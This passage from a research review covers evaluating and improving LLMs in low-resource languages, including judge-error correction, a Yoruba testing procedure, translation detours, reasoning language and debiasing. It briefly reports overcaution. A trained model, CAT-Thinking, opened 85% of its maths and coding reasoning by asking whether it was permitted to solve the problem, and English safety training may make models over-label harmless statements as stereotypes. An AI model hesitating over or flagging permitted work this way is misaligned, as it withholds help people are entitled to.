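Comparing two models is harder still, since both results are uncertain. If one passes 80% of the time and the other 75%, on separate samples of 200 articles, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the five-point lead could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same articles usually narrows the margin.

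Many published tests are too small to support the differences they report. Most of the multilingual writing tests that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed have fewer than 500 prompts per language. They compared two small models in 23 languages and found that a few Hebrew prompts were enough to show which model the judge preferred, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If two models are equally good in 20 languages, a test at the 95% confidence level will still find a "significant" difference in one language on average.

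### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

More outputs don't help if the judge is wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose people check a judge and find that it accepts 90% of good summaries and 30% of bad ones. It then reports that 60% of a model's summaries are acceptable. If the true share is θ, the judge's figure combines the good summaries it accepted with the bad ones it let through:

- 0.60 = 0.90 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)
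- 0.60 = 0.30 + 0.60 × θ
- θ = 0.50

Only half the summaries are acceptable. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general rule, which statisticians have used since 1978:

- θ = (reported share − share of bad accepted) / (share of good accepted − share of bad accepted)

This kind of error can hide a quality gap. For example, the same judge might be more accurate in English, accepting 95% of good summaries and 10% of bad ones. If 60% of the model's English summaries are good, the judge will rate 61% of the English summaries as good, compared with 60% of the Yoruba ones. The reported gap is then one point, although the true gap is ten.

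The correction works only if the judge can tell good summaries from bad ones reasonably well. If it accepted 70% of good summaries and 60% of bad ones, the correction would divide by the difference, 0.1, so a one-point change in the reported share would move the corrected estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this instability.

The rule also needs enough human ratings of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. Its film data had only three human-labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected shares were negative, which is impossible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

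That uncertainty can cancel out the benefit of having a judge. Suppose native speakers rate a random sample of 200 summaries and find half of them good, and the developer uses their ratings to estimate the 90% and 30%. Even if the judge then graded an unlimited number of further summaries, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The 200 human ratings alone would have given 50% with a margin of about 7 points. A judge this weak saves work only if the developer can reuse its error rates for other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that such reuse assumes the judge makes the same mistakes whoever wrote the text, which is not true of judges that favour their own writing.

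### Testing a summariser in Yoruba

Kreutzer and colleagues argue that developers of multilingual models should borrow the habits of machine-translation researchers, who have spent decades learning to evaluate free text. They recommend original prompts, significance tests, separate results for each language, a close look at the errors, and publication of the exact prompts and outputs. Combined with the checks for language and bias, this suggests the following procedure:

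1. Native speakers collect at least 200 articles originally written in Yoruba and write the requests themselves. Translated prompts can favour one model over another. When Kreutzer and colleagues ran prompts through another language and back, one model's average lead over its rival grew by 0.02 to 0.14, depending on the translation system, on a scale where 1 means winning every comparison.
2. A reader, not an automatic identifier, confirms that each summary is in Yoruba throughout. The developer reports this pass rate separately and counts failures in the overall result, so a model can't gain by answering its hardest requests in English.
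3. At least two native speakers rate each summary for fluency before they see the article, and then for accuracy against it. A single score would let smooth writing make up for invented facts. The raters don't know which model wrote the summary, and they never see a judge's verdict, which could sway them. The developer records which dialects they speak and how often they disagree.
4. The developer makes counterfactual pairs from the articles, for example by changing Muslims to Christians. Yoruba uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a gender pair has to differ in names or in words such as "man" and "woman". The model summarises each version several times, because two runs on the same article can also differ. Raters then check whether it drops facts or adds judgements for one group more than the other.
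5. The developer tests several judges on a random part of the human ratings, with fluency and accuracy kept apart, and picks a judge and a prompt. The remaining ratings give its error rates. If it can't tell good Yoruba from bad, the human ratings have to stand alone. If it can, it grades a larger set, and the developer publishes the corrected share with its margin, then repeats the check for each new model.

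When a human-written summary exists, chrF is also worth reporting. The 2026 review of LLM judges recommends it for catching text in the wrong variety of a language.

The procedure measures how good the Yoruba summaries are, but not how far they fall short of English ones. For that, people would also have to rate English summaries of comparable articles by the same standard. The counterfactual pairs can't show whether a bias is imported. They also cover only the groups somebody thought to include, and they miss faults that affect both versions equally, such as describing every naming ceremony as a christening.

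Raters may also overlook translationese, but rare failures are the hardest to rule out. If none of 200 summaries contains a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

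## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Some remedies target a single fault, such as output in the wrong language or an unnatural style. Broader ones are meant to improve a model's performance on all tasks in a language that made up little of its training data. Users can try the first two remedies in the table themselves, but the others require training.

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
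| Going through English | a model that translates the language well in both directions |
| Changing the language of the written reasoning | a prompt, or about 100 training examples |
| A different source language | task examples in that language, which can be translations |
| A little multilingual fine-tuning | a few dozen examples |
| Continued pretraining | a large amount of text in the target language |
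| Removing bias in English | roughly 1,000 to 95,000 English examples |

Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it less biased. Using English may help a model solve a problem and also bring in American assumptions, so each remedy needs a separate test for bias, which researchers have rarely run.

### Translating the question into English

A common workaround is to have the model translate a question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested this on eight models with 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, ten each on facts, reasoning, technical subjects, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness, using a sheet of correct answers. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

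| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, through English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five English-first models | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Two bilingual models | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| All eight | 90.7 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 |

On average, the models scored 13.8 points lower in Kazakh than in English and 16.7 points lower in Mongolian. Without one model, Aya Expanse, the gaps shrink to 6.3 and 8.0 points. Aya Expanse often wrote Kyrgyz instead of the closely related Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. Beibitkhan describes it as a model for more than 100 languages, but Cohere built it for 23, which don't include Kazakh or Mongolian.

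The "bilingual" models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, were trained on a lot of Chinese text as well as English. Going through English raised their scores by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The English-first models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost about a point. Beibitkhan suggests that these models already work through English internally. They also had less to gain, because answering directly had lowered their scores by only four or five points.

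These gains are small for a test of this size. The two bilingual models gave 100 direct answers in Kazakh, with a maximum total score of 600 points, and going through English added about 13 points. It also made answers in both languages about 40% shorter on average.

Beibitkhan concludes that models stay fluent in these languages while becoming less accurate, but the fluency scores are hard to believe. Aya's failures explain nearly all of the drop in Mongolian, so the other seven models must have averaged about 98% or more. LLM judges often accept faulty grammar, which would also produce scores this high.

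The detour seems most likely to do harm on the 20 questions about Kazakh and Mongolian culture, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

### Reasoning in English or in the user's language

Reasoning models often make the same detour without being asked, as Skorobogat and colleagues found.

Reasoning in English usually makes answers more accurate. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question, on school maths and difficult science questions. English generally did better, and its advantage was larger for low-resource languages and on the science questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated a model's Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English and gave it back to the model. Accuracy usually rose although the content was the same, so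 models seem to make better use of reasoning when it is in English.

Translation is the weak point of reasoning in English. Saji and colleagues examined the wrong answers one model gave to school maths questions after reasoning in English. They attribute 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to mistranslation, compared with 30% in high-resource languages. These figures are rough because GPT-4o mini classified the errors.

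Reasoning in English can be the better choice even when mistranslation causes a high share of the errors. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 Swahili questions right when it reasons in English and 60 when it reasons in Swahili. Even if mistranslation caused about 15 of its 20 errors in English, switching to Swahili would leave it with 20 fewer correct answers.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tried to make six open models reason in the user's language on maths and science questions in 11 languages. Just asking them to do so often failed. One model nearly always reasoned in English when asked to use French, and mostly in Chinese when asked to use Japanese. The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the reasoning themselves, stating in the user's language that the model would think in that language, and let the model continue. The table gives results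 for the two largest models, both with 32 billion parameters.

| Model and questions | In the requested language, before | After | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1, competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Distilled-R1, science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Distilled-R1, school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
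| Skywork-OR1, science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1, school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

Both models lost about a third of their correct answers on competition maths. The change on school maths was slight, and smaller models generally lost more. Current models are much stronger, so they may lose less on questions of this difficulty.

Fine-tuning had a similar drawback. Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 worked maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. When asked to reason in the language it was trained on, the model did so almost every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy.

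People may still want reasoning they can read. Reasoning in English is of little use to a pupil who asks for help with a maths problem in Telugu. Someone who can follow the reasoning may also notice that the model has misread the question, a kind of mistake that Saji and colleagues often found. Qi and colleagues assume that readable reasoning would benefit users and make them trust the model more, but they didn't test this with users. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

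### What English does to cultural questions

Maths is the same in every language, but customs are not. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to choose a language for each question:

1. A model answered 200 questions and translated its own reasoning into 30 languages. Training on these translations taught it to reason in any of them.
2. It then reasoned about each of several thousand new questions twice, once in English and once in another language.
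3. The researchers kept the version that led to the better answer, discarded ties and trained the original model on the rest.

Ye and colleagues tested the models on two sets of English questions about customs around the world. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters improved by 4.4 points on one set and 1.9 on the other, but a model with 32 billion improved by only 0.7 on each. They nevertheless argue that the advantage of switching language doesn't fade as models grow. For the questions where the model had switched, they subtracted the number of answers that became wrong from the number that became right. This net benefit stayed about the same at every size, whereas on school maths it shrank as models grew.

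The models also recalled cultural facts more accurately, by about 6 points in the two smaller sizes. This fits Diskind and colleagues' finding that models recalled more facts when they could choose which language to reason in than when they always reasoned in English.

Translating the question can also lose information. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally specific tasks in 14 languages, found that a model scored 36.40% on English translations of the prompts, 8.08 points lower than on the originals. The paper suggests that translation removes some of the cultural context. A Yoruba speaker might therefore get better answers by asking about algebra in English and about a naming ceremony in Yoruba.

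The effect on stereotypes is less clear. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) had models judge whether statements were stereotypes in the United States, the Netherlands or China. Using Dutch prompts for Dutch stereotypes and Chinese prompts for Chinese ones worked significantly better than using English in four of eight comparisons. But all four models also did better with Dutch prompts than with English ones on American stereotypes. The paper attributes this to safety training, which works mainly in English and could make models too quick to label harmless English statements as stereotypes.

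In stories, by contrast, *StereoTales* found that harmful associations changed with the language of the prompt and tended to target minorities among that language's speakers. In English, for example, they targeted working-class immigrants from Latin America. Using English as an intermediate language might therefore replace local prejudices with American ones. None of these studies tested this by having a model answer through English and counting the stereotypes in the translated reply.

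### Choosing a source language other than English

Developers usually fine-tune in English because most labelled examples are in English. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) tested whether other languages transfer better, using multilingual BERT and mT5. It measured each source language by how much of the possible performance it preserved:

- relative transfer = score in the target language after fine-tuning in the source language / score in the target language after fine-tuning in the target language itself

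For example, when judging whether one sentence follows from another in Swahili, mT5 fine-tuned in English reached 94.0% of the accuracy it had when fine-tuned in Swahili. Fine-tuned in German, it reached 96.7%. Averaged over 15 languages, fine-tuning in German or Russian gave results 1.6 to 2.5 points higher than fine-tuning in English, depending on the model. The German and Russian training examples were machine translations of the English ones, so the improvement required no new data. Human translations gave similar results, so it is unlikely that machine translation errors caused the improvement.

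The advantage isn't universal. With multilingual BERT, switching from English to German lowered the Swahili figure from 81.2% to 76.7%. The more important exception was question answering with mT5, where German and Russian did worse than English by 3.0 and 4.2 points on average. This task was the closest to generation in these experiments, because mT5 writes its answer instead of choosing a label. English had no such advantage in a version of mT5 with much less pretraining, spread evenly across languages. The best source language for a summariser may therefore depend on its pretraining.

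The paper did not measure bias. Translating English examples into German does not change their subject matter, so any American assumptions in them would remain. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found that multilingual pretraining usually added more bias than English fine-tuning did, and changing the source language would not affect the bias from pretraining.

### Adding a few examples in other languages

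A developer can fine-tune a model in more than one language. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 instructions with answers, all in English except for about 40 that were translated into 11 other languages, fewer than four per language. Another model then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned entirely in the target language. A score of 50% meant that the two were equally good.

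Those 40 examples substantially improved the answers in all 11 languages taken together. In a second experiment, a similar number of examples in Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili also improved answers in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on three languages besides English brought answers in the unseen languages close to the 50% mark, and adding more languages helped little. English answers got worse as the researchers replaced more of the English examples.

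Adding multilingual text to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced language confusion in Cohere's Command R. A drop in language confusion can't explain PaLM 2's improvement, because PaLM 2 already answered in the language of the instruction after English-only fine-tuning. The extra examples must have improved its answers in some other way.

All 12 languages were among the 50 with the most text in PaLM 2's pretraining, including Swahili, the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. The 40 examples probably taught the model to apply what it had already learned of these languages, since so few examples could not teach it a language that was barely present in its pretraining data. *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also found that, for the same amount of computation, fine-tuning one model on several languages worked at least as well as fine-tuning a separate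 model for each.

Both studies used machine-translated examples, which can make a model's writing less natural, as Samuel and colleagues found in Norwegian. Native speakers could write 40 examples in a day or two, so a developer has little reason to use machine translation for them. Shaham and colleagues did not measure bias. A few dozen examples could correct only a few cultural assumptions directly.

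### More pretraining in the target language

When a model was trained on too little text in a language, a developer can continue its pretraining on more of it. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* shows what this can make possible by comparing attempts to train two 8-billion-parameter models to reason in Japanese by rewarding them when they did so. One was Qwen 3, and the other was a Swallow model, made by continuing Qwen 3's pretraining on a large amount of Japanese text and then fine-tuning it.

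Qwen 3 so rarely reasoned in Japanese that training had almost no Japanese reasoning to reward. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 samples of its reasoning contained any Japanese. CAT-Thinking, the model based on Swallow, reasoned in Japanese every time after a few hundred steps.

The study also compared the finished models on three tests in Japanese:

| Test | Qwen 3 | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
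|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements about everyday life in Japan | 70.8% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Moral judgements collected in the US, Canada and Britain | 72.9% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Jubaku, a test of cultural bias | 92.9% | 97.9% | 85.8% |

Swallow beat Qwen 3 by 17.5 points on the Japanese judgements but by only 3 on the translated ones. Both tests were in Japanese, so better command of the language can't explain all of the larger lead. Swallow seems to have learned something about Japanese norms too, and it did better on cultural bias. Of the remedies here, continued pretraining has the best evidence of improving both language and cultural fit, although Swallow's later fine-tuning may have contributed to its results.

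Reasoning in Japanese brought no further cultural benefit. CAT-Thinking did worse than Swallow on all three tests, which seems to contradict Ye and colleagues. According to the study, this happened because the extra training, mostly in maths, code and logic, made CAT-Thinking lose some of its social judgement. This is plausible because its scores fell on the American, Canadian and British judgements too. The training also led CAT-Thinking to begin by considering whether it was permitted to solve the problem in 85% of its reasoning on maths, science and coding tests.

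Forgetting is the main risk of any further training, and the Japanese text could have made the model lose some of what it knew in English. CAT-Thinking remained competitive with Qwen 3 on most English tests, so the loss was probably small. But these tests covered maths, science and coding, so they would not show whether its English writing had become worse.

Continued pretraining reduces the number of tokens a language needs for a given text only if the developer also adds tokens for its common words and trains an embedding for each one. Training those embeddings takes text in which the words occur many times, and the languages that need the most tokens often have little of it.

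### Removing bias in English and testing elsewhere

All of these remedies are meant to improve answers, and any effect on bias is incidental. Other researchers train a model to be less biased in English and check whether the improvement carries over to other languages. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) studied this in multilingual BERT, which doesn't generate text. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) called those results promising and studied the same question in seven chat models and 20 languages in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*.

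One of their measures uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Before any training, the models averaged between 57.0% and 62.2% in languages other than English.

One study compared fine-tuning on harmless English text with fine-tuning on pairs of harmful and harmless answers, the method used in the earlier work on toxic language. Training on harmless text reduced bias, but only training on pairs reduced toxic language. Both improvements carried over to other languages, generally more strongly to those with more pretraining text. Which stereotypes weakened depended on which kinds the English examples covered.

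The training also lowered the quality of the models' text in the other languages and made them continue prompts in the wrong language more often. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave a toxic reply to a German prompt before the training and a harmless one afterwards, but the second was not in German. The toxicity score includes only replies in the right language, so it would not reflect this failure.

The translated sentence pairs test for stereotypes common in the United States, so they can miss local ones, as translated tests do in Bengali. A lower score in Arabic or Maltese shows only that the model is less likely to repeat American stereotypes in those languages, which is useful if it carried them over from English.

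Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, say that earlier debiasing methods had limited effect across languages when applied directly to a model's internal states. They trained a small network on translated transcripts of TED talks to convert those states into a space where sentences with the same meaning lie close together. Removing bias in that shared space was more effective and carried over better between languages. They tested it only in English, French, German and Dutch, which all have plenty of text and translated sentences to learn from.
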